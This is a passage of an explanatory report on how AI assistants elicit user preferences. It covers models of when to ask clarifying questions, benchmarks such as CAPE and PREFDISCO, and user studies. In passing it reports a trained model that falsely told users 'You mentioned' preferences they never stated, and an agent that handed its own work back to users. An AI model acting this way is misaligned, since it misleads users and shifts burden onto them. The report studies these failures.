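Lack of time was the main barrier (63%), followed by changes being too hard to make (33%). Mackay concluded that people "satisfice", or settle for what is good enough. In her example, someone with a report due at five o'clock has little reason to try a customisation that could save 20 minutes if it might go wrong and leave them with no report. People were most likely to customise when they first learned a program and knew least about what they would need.

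### How the cases compare with an AI assistant

| | Advance directive | Fund voting policy | Word processor settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who specify | About a third of US adults | About 2% of eligible Vanguard investors | From under 5% to 92%, depending on the study |
| Stakes for the person | Very high | Usually tiny | Small, apart from lost work |
| How often it matters | Rarely, perhaps never | Thousands of votes a year, mostly unseen | Every working day |
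| When the benefit shows | Often years later | Seldom, if ever | Usually at once |
| Ease of undoing | Easy until the person loses capacity | Easy for future votes only | Usually easy |

High stakes alone don't get most people to state their wishes, since most US adults have no advance directive. Stakes do matter within a field, as larger shareholders vote more. Software is the only one of these fields where a majority may state a preference. There, the same small annoyance recurs daily, a fix shows immediately, and a mistake does little harm. The populations and measures differ too much across fields to tell how much each condition contributes.

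Style preferences for an AI assistant resemble software settings because they matter every day and users see the effect of an instruction at once. Mackay's triggers seem to apply too, since many people revise an assistant's set-up after a disappointing result.

Many value preferences are more like a voting policy. A user who asks an agent to favour companies with good labour practices gives one instruction that affects many small purchases, and will seldom see the difference it makes. Limits on what an agent may do are closer to an advance directive, because the user writes them for situations that haven't happened yet and the agent has to interpret them. Some of an agent's actions, such as paying for a non-refundable room, also can't be undone. If these parallels hold, people will state style preferences much more readily than value preferences, even where the values matter more to them.

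The comparison fails in one important respect, because people in all three fields have to give their instructions in advance, while an AI assistant can ask when a matter comes up. People mainly fail to give these instructions because they don't know they can, don't have time or don't think the moment is right. An assistant that finds a two-hour flight and a seven-hour train can ask which the user prefers, and the user doesn't have to foresee the question or find the right menu. Low rates of standing instructions therefore don't show that people would refuse to answer an assistant's questions.

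Asking is possible in other fields, but it is harder. Page and colleagues mention an early system that watched how people used a spreadsheet and suggested ways to customise it. Hospitals usually ask new patients whether they have an advance directive and, if they don't, whether they would like to talk to someone, but staff can't ask a patient who is already unconscious. In *Only about one third of adults completed advance directives*, the ethicist Wocial says she would prefer staff to ask whom the patient has named to speak for them, and to put the discussion ahead of the documents.

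An AI agent loses much of its advantage when the user is away. If it finds at 3 a.m. that the last room in town is non-refundable, it can either wait for an answer and risk losing the room or rely on what the user told it beforehand.

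## When a question is worth the user's effort

An assistant that can reach its user can nearly always find something else to ask. Before booking the weekend away, it could ask about the budget, the journey, street noise, breakfast and the cancellation terms. Each answer should make the trip suit the user better, but it also adds to the elicitation burden, and after enough questions, answering can take as much effort as booking the trip alone. An assistant that asks nothing has to guess, and its guesses will suit some people much better than others.

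### A model of asking and guessing

Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, model this trade-off mathematically. A user's request leaves n preferences open, each a yes or a no. The user belongs to one of two clusters with opposite patterns of preferences. On a city trip, for example, one cluster might want museums and historic sites while the other wants restaurants and cafés. Few people fit a pattern exactly, so each preference departs from the cluster's pattern with probability p, independently of the others. The assistant knows both patterns, the size of each cluster and p, but not which cluster this user belongs to.

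The assistant asks about k of the preferences and guesses the other n − k. If it gets B of those guesses wrong, the user's utility is

U = n − k − B

Each question therefore costs the user as much as one wrong guess. That is a high price for a tap on a screen, so Park and colleagues also use a version in which a question costs c:

U = n − ck − B

Suppose that ten preferences are open and the clusters are equally large. Without asking, the assistant gets half of its guesses right on average, so expected utility is 5. If it asks one question, the answer settles one preference, and the best guess is that the other nine follow the same pattern. Each of those guesses is right if the answer and the guessed preference both fit the user's cluster, or if both depart from it. The probability of this is (1 − p)² + p², which equals 1 − 2p(1 − p), so the expected utility of asking one question is

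9 × (1 − 2p(1 − p))

At p = 0.1, this comes to 7.38, which is more than 5, so the assistant should ask. At p = 0.4, it comes to 4.68, so the assistant should guess. The break-even point is p = 1/3. Above that, people's preferences are so loosely connected that knowing a user likes one museum doesn't help the assistant predict their other preferences well enough to justify the question.

A second or third question helps less than the first. At p = 0.1, three answers identify the cluster more reliably than one does, but utility falls to 6.14 because the effort of answering two more questions outweighs the benefit. If each question subtracts only 0.3 from utility, three questions are the best choice, with a utility of 8.24 compared with 8.08 for one.

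Bigger tasks justify more questions because each answer informs more guesses. In the simplest case, p = 0, everyone fits a pattern perfectly and one answer reveals all the rest. A question is then worth asking if it burdens the user less than the wrong guesses it would prevent. The expected number of those wrong guesses equals the number of open preferences multiplied by the smaller cluster's share of users. With a minority of 10%, that is 3 for 30 open preferences and 0.6 for six. On this reasoning, an assistant has more reason to ask someone questions about a two-week tour than about a short email.

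### Why silence favours majority tastes

The result changes when one cluster is much larger. Suppose 90% of users belong to the majority, with ten open preferences and p = 0.1 as before. If the assistant asks nothing and guesses that everyone has the majority's tastes, average utility is 8.2. Asking one question lowers it to 7.38.

The question is useless here because its answer can't change the assistant's guesses. Before asking, the odds are 9 to 1 that the user is in the majority. Minority users are nine times as likely as majority users to give the answer typical of the minority, so hearing it brings the odds to even, which still gives the assistant no reason to switch. The guesses change only after a second such answer, which makes the odds 9 to 1 in favour of the minority.

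| Questions asked | Preferences met, majority user | Preferences met, minority user | Average utility if c = 1 | Average utility if c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 8.20 | 8.20 |
| 1 | 9.1 | 1.9 | 7.38 | 8.08 |
| 2 | 9.1 | 8.0 | 7.02 | 8.42 |

Asking two questions would increase the number of preferences met for a minority user from one to eight. It would do almost nothing for a majority user, who would still have to answer them. Because there are nine majority users for every minority user, an assistant that maximises average utility asks two questions rather than none only if each question lowers the user's utility by less than about 0.41.

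An assistant could therefore serve some people badly even if its design were free of prejudice and its model of the population's preferences were perfect. Users in the minority may not realise that answering a couple of questions would have changed the outcome, and the assistant's average ratings would still be good.

The threshold depends on counting every wrong guess as one unit of harm. If a wrong guess does ten times as much harm, the assistant should be willing to ask a question that takes ten times as much effort to answer, or about 4.1 units per question. Wrong guesses about value preferences can do that kind of harm, for example when an agent buys a non-refundable flight for someone who refuses to fly. A single threshold for all subjects would make an assistant ask too much about style or too little about values.

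The assistant in this model also can't ask people which cluster they belong to. Park and colleagues suggest this is because a cluster may have no obvious name, and people may not want to reveal, for example, their financial situation. Where a direct question is possible, it is more efficient. In the example, an honest answer to "are you in the majority?" would justify user effort of up to 0.8, so one direct question is worth about as much as two indirect ones.

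### Giving more weight to people who do badly

A designer may not want to maximise the average. Park and colleagues add a parameter, γ (gamma), for aversion to inequality, and score each policy by the sum of

U^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

over all users. When γ is 0, this is total utility. At γ = 1, where the formula is replaced by its limit, a rise from 1 to 2 counts as much as a rise from 4 to 8. As γ grows further, the score depends more and more on whoever does worst.

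They tested this on survey data from 5,000 people who had ranked ten kinds of sushi. They counted each person's top two as liked and the other eight as not liked, and set the user's effort per question at 0.3. A decision tree picked which sushi to ask about, and the assistant filled in the most likely values for the rest. Average welfare was highest with four questions, and asking needed at least three questions to improve on guessing. With γ at 5, the best number of questions was nine, and with γ at 10 it was all ten.

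The last two results are less convincing than the first. Everyone in the data likes exactly two kinds, so an assistant that guesses "no" ten times is wrong twice for each person. That gives everyone a utility of 8 without asking anything, whereas asking ten questions lowers utility by 3 and leaves everyone with 7. A designer who cared about equality could do better by changing how the assistant guesses than by having it ask about everything. The scoring also treats a missed favourite the same as any other mistake, although someone ordering sushi would probably care about it more.

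In the theoretical model, which penalizes a question as much as a wrong guess, greater aversion to inequality (a higher γ) can raise or lower the best number of questions. With 25 preferences, equal clusters and p = 0.1, that number rises from four at γ = 2 to six at γ = 5, then falls to two at γ = 10. With ten preferences, it eventually falls to zero.

The rise occurs because more answers make the assistant less likely to put someone in the wrong cluster. The fall comes from the worst outcome, in which every guess is wrong and utility is zero. An assistant that prioritizes avoiding this outcome can hedge by guessing five preferences one way and five the other, as in an itinerary of half museums and half cafés. With ten preferences, only one combination of tastes makes all ten guesses wrong, and at p = 0.1 about six people in a million have it. If the assistant asks one question first, it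 makes a different set of guesses after each of the two possible answers, and each set is entirely wrong for a different combination of tastes. The number of people with zero utility at least doubles, and it doubles again with the next question.

With extreme aversion to inequality, the assistant asks nothing and gives everybody a compromise that meets about half of their preferences, which few designers would want. This result comes from focusing on a tiny number of disasters and from treating questions as so burdensome that asking all ten would also leave everyone with nothing. Moderate aversion to inequality favours asking more, at least when preferences are closely connected.

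Asking more questions can also make results more varied, because an assistant with little information about its users can't give them very different things. Park and colleagues measured this variety by entropy, which is higher when there are more different outputs and they are more evenly spread. In the example with 25 preferences, entropy fell from 1.50 with two questions to 1.23 with four, then rose to 2.42 with six.

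### When users decide how much to say

Users also decide how much to tell an assistant, and *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) models that choice. Each user wants an output that matches their taste, but giving the AI more information about that taste takes more effort. The AI combines this information with its knowledge of the population to produce its best estimate of what the user wants. Users can also do the task without AI, which takes a fixed amount of effort.

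What people do depends on how far their taste is from the average:

- Users with common tastes say nothing and accept the default, because it is already close to what they want.
- Users with less common tastes give some information and get a better match, though usually not a perfect one.
- Users with the most unusual tastes work without AI, since explaining themselves would take more effort than doing the task.

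People with moderately unusual tastes end up with the output furthest from what they like. The default doesn't suit them, but their tastes aren't unusual enough to make working alone worthwhile. Their choice is still rational, because the time they save is worth more to them than a closer match. People can therefore rarely specify their preferences and still get a reasonable deal, even if many of them end up with something they would not have made themselves.

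When many users make these choices, their outputs become more alike. Castro and colleagues prove that, on average, a user's output with AI is closer to the population's mean than the user's own taste is. This fits an experiment they cite by Doshi and Hauser, in which access to AI made short stories more creative but also more similar. But the stories could have become more similar for other reasons, such as writers using the same suggestions.

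The effect can build up if developers train the next AI on these outputs. That AI learns from a narrower range of tastes, which makes it harder to steer towards an unusual taste, so fewer people bother and the range narrows again. Castro and colleagues call this a homogenisation "death spiral". It can happen even if the AI makes no mistakes, whereas researchers usually attribute the better-known "model collapse" to errors that accumulate over rounds of training.

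How far the spiral goes depends on the people with the most unusual tastes. If everyone uses the AI and there is a limit to how unusual a taste can be, outputs become identical after a finite number of rounds. Without such a limit, they never become identical in a finite number of rounds, though the variation may still shrink towards zero. Filtering unusual views out of the training data removes the examples that keep outputs diverse. It also harms users who hold those views and hardly benefits anyone else, because people with common tastes would have accepted the default anyway.

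Three measures slow or stop the spiral in the model. The first is to make preferences easier to state, for example through custom instructions or voice. This works best when it helps the people with the most unusual tastes, and it has to happen fast enough to keep up with the narrowing. The second is to keep it practical to work without AI. In simulations, people with unusual tastes give up on the AI, their work brings variety back into the training data, and the cycle starts again. The third is for developers to add human-made examples, especially distinctive ones, to each round of training.

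All of this is theory, and it assumes that people know what they want and could do the task themselves. Neither is true of someone planning a first trip to a city. That person is more like the user in Park and colleagues' model, who has to be asked. The two models also differ in who notices the problem. Castro and colleagues' users know how badly the default fits them and choose to put up with it, while in the other model the assistant decides for them not to ask.

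### Making a few answers go further

If a question is worth more when its answer also reveals other preferences, an assistant can make asking more worthwhile by learning how preferences are related. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, built a system called CAPE to do this for new users. The preferences concern how an assistant should explain an answer, such as how formal to be or whether to use analogies. Each task had 20 to 30 possible preferences. CAPE considered the 15 most relevant, and a typical user cared about only two to four.

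CAPE works in these steps:

1. Before meeting the user, it learns from other people's complete preference profiles. For each preference, it fits a linear regression, a formula that predicts the preference as a weighted sum of the others. People who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too, for instance.
2. It picks a question. One rule is to choose the question whose answer should most reduce the uncertainty about all the other preferences. Another is simply to ask about the most uncertain one.
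3. The user gives a rating from 1 to 5 or expresses no strong preference.
4. It updates its predictions for every preference it hasn't asked about, using the same kind of reasoning that moved the odds from 9 to 1 to even in the example above.
5. After five questions it stops, predicts the full profile and passes it to a language model, which writes the answer.

In one example, two users ask why someone might walk to work instead of driving. CAPE first asks both users about a conversational tone. It then asks the user who rates it 5 about humour and the user who rates it 1 about formal definitions. By the fifth question, it has found all three of each user's preferences.

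The table shows how well the final answers matched users' preferences. A generic answer scores 0%, and an answer written with full knowledge of the user's preferences scores 100%. The questions came from standard tests of medicine, competition mathematics, social reasoning and common sense.

| Method | Questions | Medicine | Mathematics | Social | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model told to ask | 5 | 22.3% | 29.1% | 31.4% | 18.2% |
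| Same model trained by trial and error | 5 | 71.4% | 76.2% | 71.3% | 55.2% |
| Average preferences of other users | 0 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 82.1% | 72.4% |
| CAPE | 5 | 77.4% | 80.1% | 87.3% | 78.2% |

CAPE scores highest in every subject, but the third row is at least as important. An assistant that asks nothing and applies the average user's preferences scores 75.5% across the four subjects, compared with 80.8% for CAPE. Five questions therefore add about five percentage points, an average of one point each. Most of the improvement over a generic answer comes from knowing what the average user prefers.

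The questions may still be worthwhile. These are averages over all users, and Park and colleagues' model suggests that a small average gain can hide a large gain for people with unusual tastes. Bose and colleagues don't break the results down in a way that would show whether that happened here.

Choosing the questions cleverly mattered little. When CAPE picked questions at random but still used the correlations between preferences, its scores fell by only about 0.01 on a five-point scale. In another comparison, clever selection saved one question per user. Without the correlations, asking more questions hardly improved on assuming the average user's preferences.

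The language model trained by trial and error lacked that knowledge. In mathematics, it learned to ask every user the same questions in the same order. In one medical example, four of its five questions were about things the user didn't care about.

CAPE makes each question more informative, but it always asks five, so it doesn't decide whether another is worth the user's effort. It also needs complete profiles from many people before it can start, so some people have to answer the long questionnaire that later users avoid. Its inferences about people who break the usual patterns will often be wrong. Bose and colleagues warn that the learned correlations could carry social biases, which would matter more if an assistant guessed someone's values from their taste in hotels.

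### Asking everyone the same questions

A fixed questionnaire is simpler to build and easier for a user to inspect. *FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) studied questionnaires of fewer than 100 items. Each item shows a question or a situation with three or four possible responses, and the user picks the best.

A language model first reads the whole questionnaire and lists 20 features on which the responses differ, such as how humorous or technical they are. A smaller model scores every response on each feature. The system then finds the 20 weights that best explain one user's choices, assuming the user is more likely to choose a response with a higher weighted total. Finally, it uses those weights to rank new responses and trains a personal copy of the assistant on the highest-ranked ones. Every step that uses a user's choices can run on that user's device.

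The researchers made two sets of test users. Eight wanted explanations in different styles, and ten were characters in a fantasy role-playing game. After 50 answers, the system picked the response a style user would prefer 75.3% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. After 64 answers, it picked the response a game character would prefer 69.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. The accuracy for style held up with as few as 16 answers, as did the quality of the personal assistants' responses.

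Answering sixteen questions is still a lot of work. With four responses per question, a user would have to read 64 responses before getting any benefit. The eight style users also differed in only three ways: whether they wanted simple or expert explanations, short or long ones, and a friendly or an impersonal tone. Three direct questions would have been enough to tell them apart. A questionnaire of examples makes more sense for preferences that people recognise but can't easily put into words.

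The game characters are more relevant to value preferences, because they choose actions and have different moral outlooks. GPT-4o wrote all the possible actions, and few suited Grog, an aggressive half-orc barbarian, so even the actions marked as his favourites scored only 2.87 out of 5 for fit, compared with an average of 3.46 across characters. After training on his choices, the assistant wrote new actions that scored 3.30. A questionnaire can therefore reveal something about a person even if its options don't suit them, as long as their least bad choices follow a pattern.

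### Letting a language model think of the questions

Today's chatbots generally decide for themselves what to ask, without a learned map of preferences or a questionnaire. *PREFDISCO* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 language models on this in ten subjects, with 10,000 combinations of problem and simulated user. The models could ask up to five questions before answering, and a second model scored how well each answer suited the user's preferences.

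In 61 of the 210 pairings of model and subject (29%), answers suited users less well when the model asked questions first than when it answered straight away. OpenAI's o3 did especially badly on logic problems. The best result was for Gemini 2.0 Flash on competition mathematics, where asking questions produced about 40% of the improvement that came from giving the model the user's full preferences.

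Models asked only about one and a half questions on average out of the five allowed, and those that asked more tended to match preferences better. But requiring a model to ask more doesn't reliably help. When Li and colleagues required a set number of questions, asking more improved the match in social reasoning but worsened it in mathematics and science.

Personalising also made answers less accurate. Models got 65.2% of the problems right when they answered directly, 61.8% when they were given the user's preferences, and 60.1% when they had to ask for them. Most of the loss therefore comes from trying to satisfy the preferences, however the model learns them. Neither Park and colleagues nor Castro and colleagues account for this loss, since both assume more information can only improve the output.

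All 21 models are more than a year old, and newer ones may ask better questions. Their scores can't be compared directly with CAPE's, because CAPE chose from a list of possible preferences, while these models had to generate the possibilities themselves.

In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025) let four small models ask up to ten questions to find as many as three hidden preferences. With three preferences to find, all the models succeeded about 90% of the time on medical care but only 20% to 50% on shopping. In two thirds of the settings, they needed fewer than six questions on average.

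The order of the questions mattered. When a simulated traveller who avoids spicy food asked for restaurants in Mumbai, GPT-4o mini asked about cuisine, then formality, and its third question was about dietary restrictions. Qwen2.5 began the same way but then asked about regions of India, dishes from Maharashtra and local festivals. It uncovered the problem with spicy food only with its fifth question, by which time a real traveller might have stopped answering.

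Even after finding a preference, assistants sometimes neglected it later in the conversation or applied only part of it. These were among the most common errors.

The assistant succeeded more often when it showed a draft along with its question. In a variant of the test, it presented a summary of a text, and the user could either answer the question or comment on the summary. Success rates rose from 64–80% to 80–100%, with about the same number of exchanges. The simulated users in this variant were unusually helpful, since they volunteered exactly what was missing.

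### Training an agent to spare its user

Developers can also train an agent to take into account the user's effort in answering questions. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, did this for agents that fix software or search for information. They made precise requests vague and gave the missing details to a simulated user whom the agent could question.

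The agent earned up to one point for completing the task, plus a small bonus if all its questions were easy to answer. It lost 0.1 for each question the user couldn't answer and 0.5 for each one that would take the user some work, such as reading through code. This is close to the model that subtracts c for each question, but it's more realistic because c varies with the question.

After training, the agent asked at least one question whenever a software request was vague, up from half the time before training, but it still rarely asked when the request was precise. It also became much better at finding the code that needed changing. When the researchers removed the penalty for user effort, the agent started handing its own work back to the user. It kept the user's effort low in only 38% of vague software tasks, compared with 76% with the penalty.

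### What simulated users leave out

Almost all of these results come from simulated users. Language models played the users in the tests by Li, Bose and Tsaknakis and their colleagues, and GPT-4o chose the "preferred" responses in the questionnaire study. The simulated users answer truthfully, have clear preferences and don't tire of questions. The sushi rankings come from real people, but they were filling in a survey rather than trying to get something done.

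The worked examples show how much honest and careful answers matter. Suppose people answer one question in ten wrongly, because they misread it or tap the first option. With equal clusters and p = 0.1, the utility of asking one question falls from 7.38 to about 6.7, still well above the 5 from guessing. The same error rate matters more with a 90% majority. Two questions are then worth asking only if the effort per question is below about 0.20, instead of 0.41. The assistant recognises a minority user only after two answers in a row that are uncharacteristic of the majority, and careless majority users will sometimes give both by accident.

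Fatigue has a similar effect. In that example, two questions answered carefully are worth a total effort of about 0.82. If the first takes 0.3 and the second takes 0.6 because the user is losing patience, the total is 0.9, so the assistant should ask neither. Fatigue therefore hurts minority users most, because the assistant learns their preferences only after several questions.

Training with simulated users can also give an assistant bad habits. When Bose and colleagues trained a language model with simulated users who elaborated on their answers, the model began its questions with "You mentioned", followed by preferences the user had never mentioned. The simulated users accepted these claims, so the training never corrected the habit. A real person would probably find this odd, or might adopt the suggested preference as their own.

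The tests may also underestimate how many questions an assistant needs. In the benchmark by Tsaknakis and colleagues, a judge with access to the hidden preferences ended the conversation as soon as the assistant had satisfied them all. An assistant with a real user gets no such signal, so it may stop too early or keep asking after it has succeeded.

Sun, Zhou and colleagues tested their agent with 33 participants who had programming experience, over 300 sessions, each with one of three agents. The trained agent asked questions in 98% of its sessions, and participants considered the number of questions about right in 79% of them. They gave it an overall score of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the same model before training and 3.79 for GPT-5, which solved more of the problems.

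But the participants also reported more high-effort questions from the trained agent than from the other two, even though such questions had been rare with simulated users. Some complained that it asked too much, or that it repeated itself when they didn't have the details it asked for. The agent had learned how much effort a question takes for simulated users, and real people found some of the same questions harder.

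## How people respond when an assistant asks

A clarifying question helps only if the user is willing to answer it, knows the answer, and checks what the assistant then does with it. Real people can fall short on all three, and the newest evidence is about how well they check.

### Two questions and a planted mistake

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) recruited 180 people through Prolific and gave each three everyday decisions from a set of six: buying earbuds, installing a smart lock, planning a trip to New York, renting an apartment, buying a car and booking a group dinner. Half the participants got the assistant's answer straight away, while the other half first answered two clarifying questions about each decision.

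Every decision had three parts, each combining a fixed requirement with an open preference. For the New York trip, the hotel had to cost less than $360 a night including mandatory fees, but the participant could prefer either a quiet street or a central one. The researchers wrote the answers in advance so they could plant mistakes. Each participant saw three answers, one that met every requirement and two that each broke one. For example, a faulty answer for someone who wanted a quiet hotel recommended the Refinery, described as being on a quiet side street, at $339 plus a $45 fee, which comes to $384. Participants could catch such a mistake by comparing the answer with their list of requirements.

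| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Time spent deciding whether to use it | 81.0 seconds | 60.4 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Answers that people wanted changed to suit their taste | 19% | 11% |
| "The assistant understood what mattered to me" (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
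| Satisfaction with the assistant (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

All of these differences are statistically significant. People who had answered questions liked the assistant more and checked its work less.

Some of the increase in acceptance is reasonable, because participants who were asked questions got answers that matched the preferences they had just stated, while the other group's answers followed preferences picked at random. The questions made people more likely to accept both correct and faulty answers, but no worse at telling them apart. Participants accepted correct answers 22 percentage points more often than faulty ones without questions, and 24 points more often with them.

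How much this matters depends on how often the assistant is wrong. If 10 answers in 100 are faulty and the same acceptance rates apply, asking questions would lead users to accept 13 or 14 more correct answers and about one more faulty one. That seems worthwhile when someone is buying earbuds, but perhaps not when they are making a non-refundable booking. Ordinary users may also check less than these participants did, because finding one planted mistake gives someone a reason to look for another.

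Participants accepted 60% of faulty answers when the mistake was in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it was in a part the assistant hadn't asked about. They also pointed out the mistake less often (23% compared with 37%). People who got no questions accepted 39% of faulty answers, so nearly all of the extra acceptance was on subjects the assistant had asked about.

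Zheng and colleagues offer two main explanations. People may feel that a subject is settled once they have discussed it, or the paragraph may look right to them because it reflects their answer. For example, when the hotel is on a quiet street, as they asked, the fee is easy to miss. People may also read faster because they have already thought about the subject. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because people's answers always changed the recommendation. Separating them would require a third group that received recommendations suited to their tastes without being asked any questions.

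General trust in the assistant didn't differ significantly between the groups, so people seem to have relaxed about the task without changing their minds about the assistant. Participants who later said they had spotted the specific problem still kept the faulty paragraph 24% of the time, although some of them may not have noticed it at the time.

To counter the effect, Zheng and colleagues suggest that assistants run extra checks on whatever they have asked about, and prompt users to compare the plan with their requirements. For the hotel, the assistant could show the $384 total next to the $360 limit. The researchers didn't test either idea.

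People who use an assistant for real work also check less over time. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, Anthropic found that experienced users of its coding agent tend to approve actions automatically instead of checking each one, but interrupt more often when something looks unusual. That can work well as long as mistakes look unusual, but some don't, such as a hotel that is $24 over the limit.

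### How many questions people will answer

Only 17% of the participants who got questions agreed that answering them took extra effort, and they rated the questions at about 8 out of 10 for usefulness. But these results don't show how many questions an ordinary user would accept, because everyone had to answer exactly two per decision to continue. Participants were also paid for their time, receiving £3 for a study that typically took 17 minutes. Each had completed at least 200 earlier studies on Prolific with an approval rate above 99%, so they were more used to answering questions than most people. The researchers had also written three candidates for each question and kept the best, so the questions were better than average. Someone who sends an assistant a dozen requests a day in their own time might be less willing to answer two questions before every reply.

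In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020) showed paid workers an Amazon product, hid it, and had a search system find it by asking questions such as whether a certain feature was relevant. The workers could answer yes, no or not sure, or stop. In one version, the system ignored their mistakes and used the correct answers. Workers answered 11.4 questions per product on average, and 14% said they stopped because they were tired. When the system relied on the workers' own answers, the figures were 21 questions and 34%.

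So people answered almost twice as many questions when the system worked worse. The averages reflect how long it took to find the product more than how many questions people are happy to answer. When asked directly, about half of the people who had used the first version said they would answer 6 to 10 questions. In a similar study reported in *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* (2020), 71.4% said 10 to 20. Both groups had just finished a task designed around answering questions.

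The best evidence on people who weren't paid comes from Bing, which in 2019 showed a panel above some search results with two to five answers to click. *MIMICS* (Zamani, Quispe and colleagues, 2020) contains data on 414,362 of these panels, each shown at least ten times in a month. Only 71,188 (17%) received any clicks. Searchers must have ignored the others at least 3.4 million times in total.

This figure isn't the share of searchers who click, and the authors warn that their sample doesn't represent Bing as a whole. In a second sample, with fewer rarely shown panels, 53% of panels received at least one click. About 95% of the panels in the first sample displayed only "select one to refine your search" instead of a real question.

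In *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification*, Zamani, Mitra and colleagues (2020) studied 74.6 million showings of the clarification panel. Specific questions, such as "who are you shopping for?", attracted up to several times as many clicks as the general question "what would you like to know about" a subject. People who had typed a full question into the search box were 64% more likely to click than other searchers, which is encouraging for assistants, since people usually write to them in sentences. The number of answers offered hardly affected clicks.

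Bing's users were only half as likely to click in response to its question when their query had several unrelated meanings as when it had several aspects of one subject. The researchers suspect that the top result often matched the meaning most people wanted, so users went straight to it. They could ignore the question and still get their results, which may be the main difference between a search engine and an assistant that waits for a reply.

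People seem more willing to answer questions when they can't get any further without help. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022), a review of the field, describes research on Stack Exchange, a group of websites where volunteers answer each other's questions. Posters were very likely to reply when a volunteer asked what they meant. But people who write a post have already shown that they care about the answer, and they may feel that they owe a volunteer a reply. Someone who asks an assistant to find a restaurant may not care as much or feel the same obligation.

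### A 26-minute questionnaire

An assistant could instead ask all its questions when the user signs up. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested this with a long intake survey. For five days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day talking to a chatbot about their relationships, including how to set boundaries or plan a difficult conversation. One group's chatbot had only that day's conversation to draw on. Another group's had a summary of the previous days, and a third group's had a summary of their survey answers.

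Everyone took the survey, which had a median completion time of 26 minutes. It covered:

- age, income, disability and work
- personality, and political views from left to right
- moral views, such as whether all children need to learn respect for authority
- the importance of ten values, including tradition, security and universalism
- goals for the next five years
- events of the past year, such as divorce, serious illness or losing a job
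- diet, daily habits and hobbies

The survey covered people's values in much more depth than any ChatGPT menu does, but it asked what people were like rather than how they wanted the chatbot to behave. It also asked them to disclose a lot, though they could skip questions.

Compared with the group whose chatbot had no information about them, people in the survey and memory groups rated the replies as much more personalised, with effect sizes of 0.79 and 0.67 respectively. But they didn't find the chatbot more useful, competent or appropriate, or feel closer to it. Ratings of usefulness, competence and closeness rose over the five days in all three groups.

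On the first day, people with a personalised chatbot were less willing to act on its advice than people without personalisation (d = −0.41 for the survey group and −0.35 for the memory group). Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot can come across as presumptuous if it seems to know the user too early. But the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember yet, so the cause may have been the personalisation instructions that the survey and memory chatbots both received. The survey group's willingness then rose faster than that of the group without personalisation.

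The survey also seems to have affected how people felt about asking others for advice. After five days, the other two groups were less comfortable asking friends and experts, while the survey group's comfort stayed about the same. This may be because a chatbot working from a questionnaire feels more like a machine, and so less like a replacement for a friend.

The 26 minutes of questions made people feel that the chatbot knew them, but did not make it more useful to them. Relationship advice may be an unfavourable test, because people explain the relevant facts as they talk, and their diet or job title rarely helps with a quarrel. An agent that books restaurants could do more with the same survey. The two questions in Zheng and colleagues' experiment took far less time, and each answer determined part of the recommendation.

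The study also shows roughly how many people give up even when they are paid. Of the 1,381 people who finished the survey, the researchers excluded 82 (6%), mainly because they had left too many answers blank or given nearly the same answer throughout. Another 152 never started the conversations. Of the 1,107 who completed the first day, 9.75% dropped out before the end. These people had promised to attend all five days and were offered $20 an hour, reminders and a $4 bonus for finishing. The figures leave out anyone who abandoned the survey partway. A company that gave the same survey to unpaid new users should expect to lose many more of them.

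### Interviews instead of written instructions

Custom instructions require users to think of everything themselves. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) tested whether it is easier to have a language model ask. They studied the preferences of 388 people on three topics: which online articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Some participants wrote a short paragraph about their preferences. Others spent five minutes being interviewed by GPT-4, which asked open questions or yes-or-no questions, or made up examples for them to judge. Each participant then judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 tried to predict those judgements from the participant's paragraph or interview.

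Participants found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing, and often less so, especially when they only had to answer yes or no or judge an example. The interviews also led to better predictions in most comparisons. Yes-or-no questions did better than written paragraphs on all three subjects, although the difference for the loaf of bread could have been due to chance. With only 20 to 30 people for each method and subject, the study could detect only fairly large differences.

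The question about the loaf of bread is the closest of the three to a value preference. Li and colleagues also tried replacing their participants with language models playing invented characters, which worked well for articles and email addresses but not for moral judgements about the bread. Results from simulated users on when an assistant should ask questions are therefore probably least reliable for values.

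Later studies have mostly looked at questions asked during a task. Zheng and colleagues review several of them. In health conversations, questions about the user's circumstances made answers feel more relevant. In web search, good questions encouraged people to explore a subject in depth, while poor ones hindered them. Another study, from 2026, found that clarifying questions can increase trust and confidence but also take more mental effort.

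Whether an interview saves people work depends on what they would do without it, which is why that last result seems to contradict Li and colleagues. An interview is easier than writing a paragraph of instructions, but most people never write any, so for them the interview is extra work.

### Preferences that form when someone asks

People who are willing to answer can still answer incorrectly. In the product search experiment, Zou and colleagues found that 12% to 17% of answers contradicted the description participants had just read, and that participants were unsure about roughly another 10%. Yet 98% of those in the first version said the questions were easy. The error rate didn't rise as the questions went on, so fatigue wasn't an obvious cause, but people who got tired could stop, which left them out of the later figures. A few badly worded questions received mostly wrong answers.

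Those participants had a correct answer to remember, but a person's own preferences may not exist yet. The research on travel planning found that many people work out what they want only once they see the options. One of Li and colleagues' participants wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, but then accepted one ending in .edu. An assistant following the written rule would have rejected that address.

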